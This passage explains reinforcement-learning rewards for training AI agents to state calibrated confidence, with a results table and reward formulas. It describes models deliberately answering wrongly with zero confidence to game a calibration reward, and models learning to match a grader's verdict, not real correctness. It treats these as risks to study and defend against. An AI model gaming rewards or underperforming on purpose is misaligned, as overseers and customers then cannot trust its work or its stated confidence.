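| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error, same kind | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
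|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the first phase | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward that includes confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. The reward would have penalized any delusion that raised the model's stated confidence, but Damani and colleagues didn't test for such a delusion separately, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from correcting it.

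On unfamiliar questions, the average gap was still 21 percentage points, less than half the gap with the right-or-wrong reward but far too large for an agent deciding whether to take a step it can't undo. Damani and colleagues add that the model may still give high confidence to several answers that contradict one another.

Calibration rewards can also create a new way to cheat, because a model can sometimes earn more by answering wrongly on purpose and stating zero confidence, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Suppose a developer doubles the weight on confidence, so that the reward is y − 2(q − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A model that tries to answer correctly and honestly reports its chance p of being right earns p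 − 2p(1 − p) on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half. On those questions it would do better to answer wrongly on purpose with zero confidence, which earns exactly 0. Tan and colleagues found that models do learn to do this on some questions when the reward permits it, and that well-designed rewards resist the problem.

They also prove that one can build such rewards from the exam penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed, by averaging over different confidence thresholds. One of these rewards gives q points for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the agent's stated confidence. It has an advantage where mistakes do serious harm. Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time but claims 99.99%. With the Brier score, it loses only about 0.0001 points on average, so training does almost nothing to correct it. With the other reward, it loses about 0.036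 points. Tan and colleagues report that rewards of this kind tend to make models underconfident compared with the alternatives, but that is acceptable for an agent that could erase a company's records.

Researchers are already applying and extending the approach. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward that works like a bet on each answer to calibrate an agent for medical decisions. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning, which could help if a delusion begins before the final answer.

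All these rewards depend on knowing whether an answer was right, but on long jobs the developer may have only a grader's opinion. If the grader accepts 90% of jobs and only 70% are correct, a model can earn the full calibration reward by stating 90% confidence. It has then learned to predict the grader's verdict, and a customer who relies on its confidence will expect nine jobs in ten to be correct when only seven are.

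Another option is to leave the agent unchanged and train a second model to judge its work. Damani and colleagues also tried this, and the judge's calibration error was 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on unfamiliar ones, not much worse than the model that judged itself. Because training the judge doesn't change the agent, the repair itself can't make the agent a better planner or teach it to fool a grader. A developer could then require the agent to ask a person whenever the judge's confidence was too low. This is the narrowest of the repairs, but it needs two large models instead of one, and the customer would pay for an agent that asks more questions without being any better at the work.
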